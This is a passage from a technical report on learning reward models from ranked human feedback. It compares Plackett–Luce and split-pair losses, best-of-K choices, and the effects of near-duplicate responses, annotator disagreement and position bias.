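$$\text{Split pairs:}\quad \|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma_2^2\, n}}$$

C is an unspecified constant. L and B are upper limits on the lengths of φ and θ, with $\gamma_1 = e^{-4LB}$ and $\gamma_2 = 1/(2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB})$. These two factors account for cases where rewards are so far apart that annotators' choices become predictable and provide little information.

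Theorem 4.3 implies that, with enough data, the Plackett–Luce loss is at least as accurate as split pairs, even though the two bounds alone favour split pairs by a margin that grows with K. As n grows, both estimates approach a normal distribution around the true weights. The variance is the inverse of the Fisher information for the Plackett–Luce loss and is given by the sandwich formula for split pairs. General statistical theory shows that the sandwich variance cannot be the smaller of the two.

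### Why the two kinds of result seem to disagree

The K⁴ appears in an upper bound on the error, and the actual error may be much smaller. Zhu and colleagues write that their bound is probably loose in K, and that the apparent advantage of split pairs probably comes from a loose analysis of the other estimator. Such proofs combine several worst cases, such as the noisiest possible gradient and the flattest possible loss, that may never occur together. The asymptotic theorem gives the exact variance only in the limit of infinitely many rankings, and it doesn't give the number needed to get close.

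The calculation for equal rewards shows how loose the bounds are. The counts in the table also apply to a linear reward if the responses to each prompt are independent samples and their rewards are close together. Under these conditions, the mean squared error of the reward gaps approaches 4d/(ne), where e is the effective number of comparisons per ranking. Going from two responses to four divides this error by 3.8 with the Plackett–Luce loss and by 3.6 with split pairs, but it multiplies the square of the first bound by 16 and leaves the square of the second unchanged.

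The γ factors widen the gap. If L and B are both 1, 1/γ² is about 2,981 in the Plackett–Luce bound and 91 in the split-pairs bound. This difference comes from the proofs as much as from the losses.

Zhu and colleagues also ran simulations with K = 4 and K = 9. They drew the features and the true weights from a three-dimensional normal distribution and used between 10 and 500 rankings. Both estimators' errors shrank with more data. The Plackett–Luce estimator ended up with the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for nine responses than for four. This matches the asymptotic theorem. However, the simulated annotators followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly, so the result supports the theory but doesn't show that the advantage would be the same with human rankings.

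A language model that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward may choose one that the data barely cover and whose estimate is high by chance. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses where this rule loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for any number of comparisons n above one. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated reward makes this shortfall shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The example uses pairs, which are a special case of K-wise comparisons, so a listwise loss alone does not protect against poor coverage.

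### A fixed number of responses to read

Hajek and colleagues studied partial rankings nine years earlier, without features. In their setting there are n items, each with its own reward, and m annotators who each rank k of them, so the annotators read mk items in total. They prove that mk must grow at least in proportion to n for any method to recover the rewards reliably, and that n log n is enough if annotators receive items at random.

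The upper limit holds for the Plackett–Luce likelihood, for all pairs with the 1/(k − 1) weights, and for a third method that uses only pairs with no item in common. So once mk is fixed, the choice of loss and the length of the rankings have little effect on the growth rates.

The constants do depend on the length of the ranking. The lower limit on the squared error of any unbiased estimate contains the factor 1/(1 − H_K/K), whose denominator is the earlier K − H_K divided by K. The factor is 4 for pairs, 2.1 for rankings of four and 1.5 for rankings of nine, and it approaches 1 for long rankings. So when rewards are equal, full rankings can reduce the squared error to at best a quarter of what pairs give for the same amount of reading.

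Hajek and colleagues simulated full rankings of 1,024 items and split each one into smaller groups, with group sizes from 512 down to 2, so every version contained the same number of ranked items. With equal rewards and plenty of data, the squared error was about four times as large for pairs as for the longest rankings. When the true rewards ranged from −2 to 2, it was about six times as large. So in this simulation, assuming equal rewards did not exaggerate the advantage of long rankings over pairs.

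They also consider an imaginary observer who sees the annotator's noisy impression of each item as an exact number. By the same counting, K such numbers would be worth 2(K − 1) comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 16 for nine. A ranking of nine captures 77% of the information in the nine numbers. No loss function could extract 36 comparisons' worth of information from that ranking, because even the exact numbers are worth only 16.

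### Independent pairs within a ranking

Pairs from the same ranking are dependent only if they share a response. In the noisy-sorting account of the Plackett–Luce model, the comparison of A with B and the comparison of C with D depend on separate impressions, so a ranking of K responses always contains K/2 independent comparisons (rounded down).

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses this property to extend its results from pairs to rankings. Its algorithm estimates a reward by comparing a new sequence of actions with a fixed reference many times. One ranking of several copies of both provides about K/2 of these comparisons. The number of queries falls roughly in proportion to K, until one query supplies all the repetitions the algorithm needs.

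They doubt that this would work with people. They write that the gain "might be an artifact" of the Plackett–Luce model, because one person is unlikely to judge several copies of the same two items independently. Independence is more plausible when the responses differ, but an annotator who prefers short answers will still favour them in every pair.

Using only disjoint pairs simplifies the statistics, since ordinary formulas for independent data apply, but it wastes much of the ranking. Four responses yield two comparisons this way, instead of the 3.6 from the split-pairs loss, and nine responses yield four instead of 10.8.

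### Choosing the best and ranking the rest

Best-of-K choices contain little information about poor responses, a weakness that the table of effective comparisons understates. Suppose A, B, C and D have true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In 1,000 four-way choices, C would win about 87 times and D about 32 times. Only those 119 choices help establish the gap between C and D. In contrast, 1,000 full rankings would all compare C with D, so they would provide at least eight times as much information about that gap.

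Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, prove a general version of this. They ask how many judgements of a fixed set of items it takes to put the items in the right order, allowing mistakes only between items whose rewards differ by less than ε. The annotator's errors can follow any distribution in a broad family that includes the normal and the Gumbel. If V is an upper limit on the variance of these errors, the worst-case requirements, up to logarithmic factors, are

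$$\text{full rankings:}\ \frac{V}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{best-of-K choices:}\ \frac{V}{P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where P_min is the probability that the least likely winner comes first. They prove lower limits of the same form, so no cleverer algorithm can avoid the dependence on P_min. Since P_min is at most 1/K, best-of-K choices need at least about K times as many judgements in the worst case. In the example above, P_min is 0.032 and the factor is 31.

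Their algorithm for full rankings counts how often each item beats every other item, so splitting the rankings into pairs is enough to reach the best possible growth rate here too.

Whether this weakness matters depends on what the reward model is for. Alovisetti and colleagues point out that Saha and Gopalan's 2019 analysis of best-of-K choices found no such weakness because it measured mistakes by differences in $e^{r}$ instead of r. On that scale, confusing two poor responses adds almost nothing to the error. Such confusion also matters little to a developer who uses the reward model only to pick the best of many samples. A developer who needs accurate reward differences across the whole range has more reason to ask for full rankings.

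Theoretical work on best-of-K choices also goes back further. According to Zhu and colleagues, Nihar Shah and colleagues had already extended results for pairs to K items in 2015, but only for annotators who pick a single winner and for items without features. Both groups consider only small K because people find it hard to compare many items at once. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation of no more than seven.

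The results of a small experiment outside language models match the ordering in the table. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared updates from a full ranking with updates from a single preferred option in a driving simulator and a lunar-landing game, using 25 queries per run. Rankings gave significantly better results with both three and five options, and rankings of three did as well as single choices from five. For equal rewards, the calculation gives 2.33 comparisons for a ranking of three and 1.6 for a choice from five.

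### Choosing which responses to show

The results so far take the responses as given, but a developer can also choose the prompts and responses whose ranking would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. Two papers from 2024 did this with methods from optimal experimental design. Mukherjee and colleagues started with a list of K candidate answers for each question and chose which questions to send to annotators. In the paper by Thekumparampil and colleagues, there was a single question with many answers, and they chose which K of them to show.

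*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) points out that the guarantees in both papers get worse as K grows, as in Zhu and colleagues' first theorem. According to its summary, the error bound grows with K² in the 2023 analysis and with K³ in the two later ones. A ranking of five responses can always be reduced to a pair, so it contains at least as much information as the pair.

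Their own method, M-AUPO, receives a random prompt in each round and starts with the two responses whose comparison would be most informative. It then adds responses one at a time, as long as the average uncertainty of the set does not fall, up to a maximum of K. The annotator ranks the set, and the method updates its estimate of a linear reward. After T rounds, it picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. With |S_t| for the number of responses in round t, the expected shortfall from the best response is at most

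$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d}{T}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|S_t|}} \;+\; \frac{d^2}{\kappa T}\right), \qquad \kappa = e^{-6B},$$

for the split-pairs version, where Õ hides constants and logarithms. If every set has K responses, the leading term is $d/\sqrt{KT}$, which shrinks as K grows. The version with the Plackett–Luce loss has the same leading term, but its other term is larger by a factor of K⁴.

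They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of $d/(K\sqrt{T})$. The two limits differ by a factor of √K, so doubling K might halve the error or only divide it by about 1.4. The Fisher information suggests the smaller gain. The proof of the lower limit uses examples in which all rewards are nearly equal, where the information in a ranking grows roughly in proportion to K, so the error falls roughly as 1/√K.

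The guarantee takes effect only after a very large number of rounds. With K = 4, B = 1 and hidden constants of 1, the leading term exceeds the other term only when T is above about 650,000 × d², which is about 16 million rankings for five features.

In experiments, the benefit appeared much sooner. Lee and colleagues simulated 100 prompts with 100 responses each and five features, and the shortfall after 200 rounds decreased as K rose from 2 to 10. With K = 5, they compared M-AUPO with three alternatives:

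| Method | Shortfall, Plackett–Luce loss | Shortfall, split-pairs loss |
|---|---|---|
| Thekumparampil and colleagues' method | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Pairs of the current best and a random response | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Five random responses | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Choosing the responses well cut the error by roughly half or more compared with choosing the same number at random. Thekumparampil and colleagues' method did poorly because it was designed for a single question and so treats each prompt separately.

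Split pairs did better than the Plackett–Luce loss here, although the asymptotic theory favours Plackett–Luce. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how M-AUPO chooses responses. It can compute its selection criterion exactly with split pairs, but has to approximate an average over possible rankings with the Plackett–Luce loss. The comparison is therefore between two complete procedures, and does not contradict the theoretical result, which is for losses applied to the same data.

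They repeated the test with 5,000 prompts from each of two public datasets, using 2,048 features from a small language model. Over 20,000 rounds, with K from 2 to 7, larger sets again gave a smaller shortfall. They generated the rankings from "true" rewards supplied by a separate reward model, so this test didn't use human judgements either.

### More responses per prompt or more prompts

For a fixed number of prompts, the theory clearly favours long rankings. A labelling budget is usually a limit on annotators' time, however. Suppose again that reading a prompt takes 60 seconds and reading each response takes 20, and ignore the time needed to decide on an order. For equally good responses, one hour of work then gives:

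| K | Seconds per prompt | Prompts per hour | Comparisons' worth, full ranking | Comparisons' worth, best-of-K choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 120 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| 4 | 140 | 26 | 99 | 39 |
| 9 | 240 | 15 | 185 | 27 |

Full rankings yield much more per hour than pairs. Best-of-K choices yield almost no more than pairs, and beyond five responses they yield less. Full rankings stay ahead even when sorting time is included. Sorting four items can take up to 5 comparisons, and sorting nine up to 19. If each comparison takes 10 seconds, the hourly figures for full rankings become 33 for pairs, 73 for four responses and 103 for nine.

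The table leaves out the value of seeing different prompts. In an hour, an annotator can rank nine responses to each of 15 prompts or compare two responses to each of 36. Meta chose binary comparisons for Llama 2 mainly because they allowed it to collect the most diverse prompts, according to its 2023 paper on the model. Annotators on that project wrote their own prompts, so each additional prompt took time to write as well as time to read the responses.

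A small extension of the calculation shows when this is the right choice. Suppose the importance of some quality, such as brevity, varies from prompt to prompt, and the reward model has to learn its average importance. Let ρ be the variance of its importance across prompts, divided by the variance of an estimate from a single comparison. With n prompts, the squared error is roughly proportional to (ρ + 1/e)/n, where e is the effective number of comparisons per ranking. Longer rankings reduce only the 1/e. Using the reading times above, the annotator time needed for a given accuracy, as a share of the time needed with pairs, is:

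| Variation between prompts, ρ | Pairs | Rankings of four | Rankings of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 37% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 46% | 39% |
| 1 | 100% | 88% | 130% |
| 3 | 100% | 114% | 185% |

Pairs work best when ρ exceeds about 2.4, meaning that the variation between prompts is larger than the noise in a single judgement. When the variation is moderate, rankings of three or four responses work best. The best number of responses to show therefore depends on how much preferences vary between prompts, which a developer could estimate from a pilot study with several responses per prompt.

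These calculations, like the Plackett–Luce model, assume that annotators are equally accurate however many responses they rank. If people rank nine responses less carefully than they compare two, the advantage of long rankings shrinks or disappears.

The theory also treats the features as fixed, while developers usually train the whole network, a difference from InstructGPT that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. This matters for the choice of loss. With fixed features and a fixed weight for each pair, the same reward model fits best whether the trainer shuffles the pairs or groups them by prompt, so the theory cannot explain the overfitting that OpenAI saw with shuffled pairs. If a network can memorise individual responses, the difference between 3.6 and 3.83 comparisons per ranking may be one of the smaller concerns.

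## Where people's rankings depart from the model

The figures for how much information a ranking provides assume that annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model. In practice, annotators treat two near-identical responses almost as one option, differ in what they want, and make errors that depend on a response's position on the screen or in the ranking. Some of these departures distort only the size of the gaps between rewards, but near-identical responses can lead a reward model to prefer the kind of response that most people like less.

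### Near-duplicates and IIA

Luce assumed that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is available. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The softmax satisfies IIA because the odds of choosing x over x′ are $e^{r_x}/e^{r_{x'}}$, a ratio that involves no other response.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, show the problem with guesses at a stranger's favourite pet. Half the population loves dogs and half loves cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", people split evenly, so a model with equal rewards fits. Now add "feline". Dog lovers still choose "dog", while cat lovers pick at random between two words for the same animal:

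| Options shown | People's choices | Softmax with equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| dog, cat, feline | 50%, 25%, 25% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Adding "feline" as a third response moves the odds of "dog" over "cat" as the top choice from even to 2 to 1, although no one's preference between dogs and cats has changed. The Plackett–Luce model can be described as sorting responses by noisy scores, with an independent error for each response. That independence fails here because a person who likes cats will score both "cat" and "feline" higher.

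### When the less popular answer gets the higher reward

Xu and colleagues studied how this affects reward learning in a simple model with two types of people and two types of response. Each person prefers responses of their own type and is indifferent among them. A share p of people are type 1, and the starting language model writes a type-1 response with probability ζ. Annotators pick the best of K sampled responses, and the reward model learns one number for each response type.

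Xu and colleagues prove that for K ≥ 3 and unlimited data, training gives type 2 the higher reward whenever

$$p < F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta-\zeta^K}{1-\zeta^K-(1-\zeta)^K}.$$

F(ζ) is the average share of type-1 responses in the sets that contain both types. The condition makes sense because the softmax loss scores individual responses. Suppose type 1 makes up 70% of the responses in mixed sets but gets only 60% of the choices. A typical type-1 response then wins less often than a typical type-2 response, even though most people want type 1.

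With two responses, the formula gives 1/2, so the majority always wins. With three, it gives (1 + ζ)/3. If the starting model writes type-1 responses 80% of the time, the majority must exceed 60% to win with three responses, 66% with four and 78% with ten. The failure is therefore more likely when the starting model already favours the popular type.

In simulations with p = 0.6 and ζ = 0.8, reinforcement learning on the fitted reward produced almost only the popular type when annotators compared two responses, but almost only the unpopular type when they compared more. DPO failed in the same way, and Xu and colleagues prove that the same condition applies to it.

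Some methods that use the language model's own log-probability as the reward fail even when each ranking contains only two responses. If 60% of people prefer any type-1 response to any type-2 response, such a method makes each type-1 wording 1.5 times as probable as each type-2 wording. With 10 wordings of type 1 and 100 of type 2, the popular type gets only 15/115, or 13%, of the total probability. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since there are more ways to word them.

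They also ran an experiment with a real reward model, built on the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2. The only prompt was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer it in a few words and GPT-4 with some background. GPT-4 also played the annotator. In 30% of cases its instructions were to want a concise answer, and in 70% to want an informative one, which led it to choose GPT-4's responses about 70% of the time however many it saw. There were two training sets of 800 queries each:

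| Responses in each query | Accuracy on 1,000 new pairs |
|---|---|
| One from GPT-3.5, one from GPT-4 | About 70% |
| One from GPT-3.5, three from GPT-4 | Below 50% |

Under IIA, raising the number of informative answers from one to three should cut the concise answer's share from 30% to 12.5%. The share stayed at about 30%, so the fitted model had to give the concise answer a higher reward. (The paper's own illustration starts from a share of 2/5 and has IIA raising it to 2/3. The correct figure is 2/11.)

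The experiment shows that a neural reward model can fail in the predicted way, but not how often that happens. Xu and colleagues say that other prompts gave similar results but report only this one. They set the one-to-three ratio themselves, simulated the annotators, and used a factual question with a one-line answer, which produces unusually similar responses. They also trained only on best-of-four choices, so the experiment doesn't test full rankings.

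### The same population under three losses

Xu and colleagues illustrate the failure with three responses, two (y₁ and y₂) of the type that 60% of people prefer and one (y₃) of the type that 40% prefer. They work out only the best-of-three case. The comparison with the other losses below is this report's own calculation, which assumes that data is unlimited and that people randomly order responses they like equally. By symmetry, y₁ and y₂ get the same strength, which can be set to 1. Let t be the strength of y₃. In a direct comparison, 40% of people prefer y₃ to y₁, so the correct value is t = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

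**Best-of-three choice.** People choose y₁, y₂ and y₃ with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The softmax matches these exactly when t, the weight of y₃ relative to y₁ or y₂, is 0.4/0.3 = 4/3. The reward model then ranks y₃ above the other two, when it should rank it below them.

**Plackett–Luce on full rankings.** Sixty per cent of people put y₁ and y₂ first in either order and y₃ last. The other 40% put y₃ first. Leaving out constants, the expected log-likelihood is

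$$0.4\log t - \log(2+t) - 0.6\log(1+t).$$

The middle term comes from the first choice, which everyone makes among all three responses. The last term comes from the 60% whose second choice is between a response they like and y₃. Setting the derivative to zero gives $1.2t^2 + t - 0.8 = 0$, so t = 1/2. The order is right, but the reward gap is log 2 = 0.69 instead of log 1.5 = 0.41.

When full rankings are split into pairs, y₃ wins 40% of the time against each of the other two responses, which split evenly against each other. Setting t to its correct value, 2/3, fits all three pairs exactly.

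The same method applies to the mix in the Oppenheimer experiment, with one response that 30% of people prefer and three that 70% prefer:

| Data and loss | Predicted support for the popular type, three responses (truth 60%) | Four responses (truth 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K choice, softmax | 43% | 44% |
| Best-of-K choice, split into winner–loser pairs | 43% | 44% |
| Full ranking, Plackett–Luce | 67% | 80% |
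| Full ranking, split pairs | 60% | 70% |

In this population, converting a choice among several responses into winner–loser pairs is not more robust, though Xu and colleagues suggest that converting such choices into pairs might be. The pair y₁, y₃ enters the data only when one of the two wins, which happens 30% of the time for y₁ and 40% for y₃. People who choose y₂ would also put y₁ above y₃, but a best-of-K choice doesn't record that preference. The protection comes from the full ranking, which does record it.

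For full rankings, split pairs do better in this comparison. The Plackett–Luce loss extracts about 6% more information than split pairs from a ranking of four if the model holds, but it overstates the gap by 71% in the three-response case. The difference would not matter to a developer who only picks the highest-scoring sample, but it might matter to one who runs reinforcement learning against the rewards.

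If only best-of-K choices are available, the remedy is to deal with the duplicates. Merging y₁ and y₂ into one option restores the 60 to 40 split. For responses that are similar but not identical, economists use the nested logit model. It puts similar options in a group, or nest, and gives the nest as a whole the weight

$$\Big(\sum_{i \in \text{nest}} e^{r_i/\lambda}\Big)^{\lambda}, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1.$$

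With λ = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and as λ approaches 0 the members count as one option. In the three-response case the fitted strength of y₃ becomes $\tfrac23 \cdot 2^{\lambda}$, so the reward model ranks the two types correctly when λ is below about 0.58.

### How large the effect is in practice

The best measurements come from Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. They had eight language models answer 200 prompts, then showed the answers to four AI judges two or three at a time. Some sets of three contained two answers from sibling models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and one from an outsider. In other sets, an unrelated answer of similar strength replaced one sibling's answer. Under IIA, the odds of the outsider beating the remaining sibling should be the same in both kinds of set.

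Across all prompts, the sibling's presence raised the log odds of the outsider by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). For exact duplicates of equal appeal, as in Xu and colleagues' population, the shift would be log 2, or about 0.69. A shift of 0.10 corresponds to a λ of about 0.85, close to most of the values that Bakshi and colleagues estimated directly.

Pooling prompts can create such a shift. If two siblings do well on the same prompts, their pooled results can break IIA even when each individual choice obeys it. A reward model scores responses to one prompt, so the relevant comparison is within prompts. That comparison gave a shift of only 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. Two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, each showed a clear effect of 0.12, and the other two showed none.

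The human evidence is weaker. Bakshi and colleagues analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated up to four answers on one screen. With each model's average removed, people's ratings had a correlation of 0.50 for two versions of the same model and 0.14 for unrelated models, which is the shared error the theory predicts. But the effect on choices was clear for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1, where it was 0.40, and those two models sometimes gave identical answers.

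At a λ of 0.85, three similar responses competing with one different response would each lose about 0.16 points of reward. The true gap in the Oppenheimer experiment is 0.85 points, so the order would not change. An effect of this size would change the order only when the true rewards are close. The effect is uncertain in the most common case in reward modelling, where all K responses are sampled from a single model. Those responses can be more alike than answers from two sibling models, and Bakshi and colleagues did not test such sets.

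The Bradley–Terry model also fits less well when people compare only two responses and the two are similar. In 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Across all pairs of versions of the same model, the log odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted, which turns a predicted 70% into 76%. Shared errors would explain this, because they cancel in a direct comparison and leave less noise. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Stiennon and colleagues' dataset of human comparisons of summaries. For two samples from one model, the multiplier was 1.17 over the whole dataset, but the pattern was not clear in the training part alone.

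AI judges may depart from IIA more than these figures suggest. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models on six axioms of rational choice and found IIA the weakest in every part of its sample, although the models were making economic choices, not choosing between responses. A developer can test a judge directly by showing it responses A, B and C, then A, B and D, with A and B in the same positions, and counting how often its preference between A and B changes. This design comes from *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025).

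### When annotators want different things

Splitting rankings into pairs gave the right answer in the three-response case partly because that population is so simple. Suppose a prompt has a short answer, a long answer, and another long answer with a small error. Sixty per cent of people want brevity and rank them short, long, flawed. The other 40% want detail and rank them long, flawed, short. So 60% of people prefer the short answer to either of the others.

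Fitting the split-pairs loss makes each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. The long answer averages 1.4 wins per ranking, because everyone puts it above the flawed one, while the short answer averages 1.2. The long answer therefore gets the higher reward, and the reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer it to the short one. The Plackett–Luce loss gives a slightly worse prediction of 62%. Fitting the best-of-three choice ranks the two answers correctly here, since 60% of people choose the short answer and 40% the long one, but no loss is reliable for every mixed population.

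Ranking options by their average number of wins is a voting rule called the Borda count, which has long been criticised because adding a candidate can change the order of the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found the same kind of reversal in simulated training. With two options, the trained model chose the majority's favourite, but when the data included a third, it nearly always chose the other of the original two. The paper's alternative, which selects a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats on average, made the same choice in both cases.

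Near-duplicate responses can also change the Borda count ranking. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding one near-copy of a response can substantially change the rewards that standard pairwise training learns. In their demonstration, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions featuring romance got the highest average reward at first, but descriptions featuring art did after the team added near-copies to the data.

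The proposed remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other response in the data, and multiplies a pair's loss by the weights of its two responses. Suppose three responses sit at three corners of a square. The two at opposite corners each have a weight of 0.375, and the one between them has 0.25. Adding a near-copy next to one of the opposite corners gives the original and the copy a combined weight of 0.42, while the other opposite corner drops to 0.34 and the response between them to 0.24. The copy takes most of its weight from the original. With these weights, the rewards in the Paris test hardly changed.

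Procaccia and colleagues assume many comparisons of every pair, but only one annotator sees a typical response in a preference dataset. They also say that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not fall into such distinct categories. Removing near-duplicates before annotation is simpler and also saves reading time.

Another option is to model the groups. A mixture of Plackett–Luce models gives each group g its own rewards and a share π_g of the population:

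$$L = -\log \sum_g \pi_g\, P(\text{ranking} \mid r^{(g)}).$$

The usual fitting method, expectation–maximisation, alternates between estimating the probability that each annotator belongs to each group and refitting each group's rewards with those probabilities as weights. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) also estimates the number of groups from the data. It found one large group in a panel of reviewers, plus a single outlier who might otherwise have swayed the panel's decision.

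Full rankings can reveal that a single model is inadequate. In Xu and colleagues' three-response case, nobody ranks y₃ in the middle, but the fitted Plackett–Luce model gives a 27% probability to orders that put it there. Pairwise comparisons can't show such patterns, since "dog", "cat" and "feline" all tie in pairs, as three unrelated words might. Only a choice among all three shows that the same people support "cat" and "feline".

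*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when errors are normally distributed, no number of pairwise comparisons can determine how people's liking for one item correlates with their liking for another, whereas best-of-three choices can. In a test on artificial data with strong correlations, the model used a person's ranking of four items to predict which of two other items the person would prefer. Its accuracy was 79% after training on best-of-three choices and 50%, the same as guessing, after training on pairs.

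The gain on real preferences was small. On a dataset where every person ranked the same ten kinds of sushi, three-way training reached 68% accuracy, compared with 66% for an ordinary model with IIA. On film and joke ratings, the two accuracies were within about a percentage point. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to strong average preferences, which a single reward per item already captures.

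Even a perfect model of the groups needs the right data. If half of annotators prefer A to B, the annotators may be two groups with firm, opposing opinions or one group choosing at random. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), no estimator can tell these cases apart using only anonymous forced choices. Asking the same annotator twice, or allowing "neither" as an answer, gives information that forced choices lack. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly proves that minimising a loss over anonymous comparisons cannot recover how much people's reward gaps vary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews work that reaches similar conclusions and recommends richer feedback. Recording who gave each label takes almost no effort and makes mixture models far more useful.

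After finding the groups, a developer still has to decide how to combine their rewards. Averaging the rewards favours groups with strong preferences, while following the majority ignores how strongly people feel.

### How much annotators agree

When choosing the best of four responses, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired annotators less often, and only 38% of the time on positive style. Ouyang and colleagues report that the people who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group who had labelled none of it agreed 77.3% of the time.

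This much disagreement is not evidence against the Plackett–Luce model. Suppose four responses have true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and two annotators each draw a ranking from the model. They will agree on 72% of the pairs, close to InstructGPT's figure, but on the best response only 48% of the time and on the full order only 16% of the time. Most long rankings should therefore differ even when the model is right, and a better test is whether the errors follow the pattern it predicts.

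Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well reward models predict the preferences of labellers whose data they weren't trained on. They divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the group left out. The small drop suggests that the models were not just learning individual quirks. But it doesn't rule out camps of labellers with opposing preferences, because a camp with members in all five groups would influence both the training and test data.

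### Noise that changes with rank

The Plackett–Luce model assumes that annotators are as careful about their last choice as about their first. Econometricians doubted this as soon as they began fitting the model to survey data. Randall Chapman and Richard Staelin in 1982, and Jerry Hausman and Paul Ruud in 1987, found that people's lower ranks were noisier than their first choices, perhaps because people think hard about their favourite and then rank the rest less carefully.

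Hausman and Ruud's solution was to let the scale of the noise vary by stage. In the notation for reward models, each stage k gets a temperature τ_k:

$$P(1 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k/\tau_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j/\tau_k}}, \qquad \tau_1 = 1.$$

Suppose C is truly two points better than D, but annotators are twice as noisy by the time they compare the two. They rank C above D 73% of the time instead of 88%. Fitting the ordinary loss to these rankings gives a gap of one point, but setting τ = 2 at that stage recovers the correct gap of two.

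Two simpler alternatives are to give the later stages less weight or to rank only the top few responses. A smaller weight reduces the influence of the noisy choices but doesn't correct the gap they imply. Ranking only the top few removes that influence, but also removes most of the information about poor responses.

Both can also bring back the problem with near-duplicates. In Xu and colleagues' three-response case, fitting the first stage alone gives y₃ the highest reward, and only the second stage corrects this. If the second stage has a weight below 0.22, y₃ gets the highest reward again. When stages fitted separately disagree, the cause may therefore be a mixed population rather than tired annotators.

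For responses from language models, the top ranks may even be noisier than the bottom ones. In Devine's repeated GPT-4 rankings, the bottom response kept its place more than twice as often as the top one, perhaps because a bad answer stands out more than the best of several good ones. If human annotators behave similarly, keeping only the top ranks would discard the most reliable part of the ranking. A developer can test this by having some annotators rank the same responses twice and comparing how stable each position is.

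### Position on the screen and length of the list

The position of a response also affects how annotators rank it. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) models each crowd worker as having their own position bias as well as their own tastes. AI judges are also sensitive to order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats one model's inconsistent choices as a mixture of several stable orderings, so even a single judge may behave like a group of judges with different preferences.

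Shuffling the responses for each annotator keeps position from favouring any particular response, but choices that depend only on position remain as noise, spread evenly over the responses. Bakshi and colleagues estimated that about 12% of people's choices in PRISM were unrelated to content. If four responses have true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and 12% of choices are random, a best-of-four loss would learn gaps of 0.92, 0.80 and 0.61 instead of the true gaps of 1. The bottom gap shrinks most because the worst response wins so rarely that a few random choices greatly increase its share of wins.

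A trainer who knows the order on screen can estimate the position effect directly by adding a term for each slot to the scores:

$$P(i) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{r_i+b_{s(i)}}}{\sum_j e^{r_j+b_{s(j)}}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

Here s(i) is the slot where response i appeared, b is the advantage of that slot, and ε is the share of random choices. Bakshi and colleagues used a model of this form for their AI judges. After training, the developer drops b and ε and keeps only the rewards.

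Longer lists make every judgement harder because annotators must hold more texts in mind. *Modeling Preferences* notes that ranking imposes a high cognitive load on judges, and Zhu and colleagues repeat advice to stop at seven items. Neither reports how accuracy changes with list length for language-model responses, but we can calculate how large a loss of accuracy would cancel the benefit of longer lists. With the reading times used earlier and equally good responses, an hour of ranking nine responses yields 1.87 times as much information as an hour of ranking four. Information is inversely proportional to the square of the noise, so the advantage disappears if annotators' errors are 37% larger with nine responses than with four. If sorting time counts too, a 19% increase is enough.

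## Reward models that read all the responses together

The reward models described so far score each response separately, and the responses are compared only in the loss. Some newer reward models take the prompt and all K responses as one sequence, so the network can compare the responses before scoring them. This has raised accuracy in several experiments, most clearly when one response exposes an error in another. But a response's score then depends on which other responses are in the sequence, and often on their order.

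### Packing responses without mixing them

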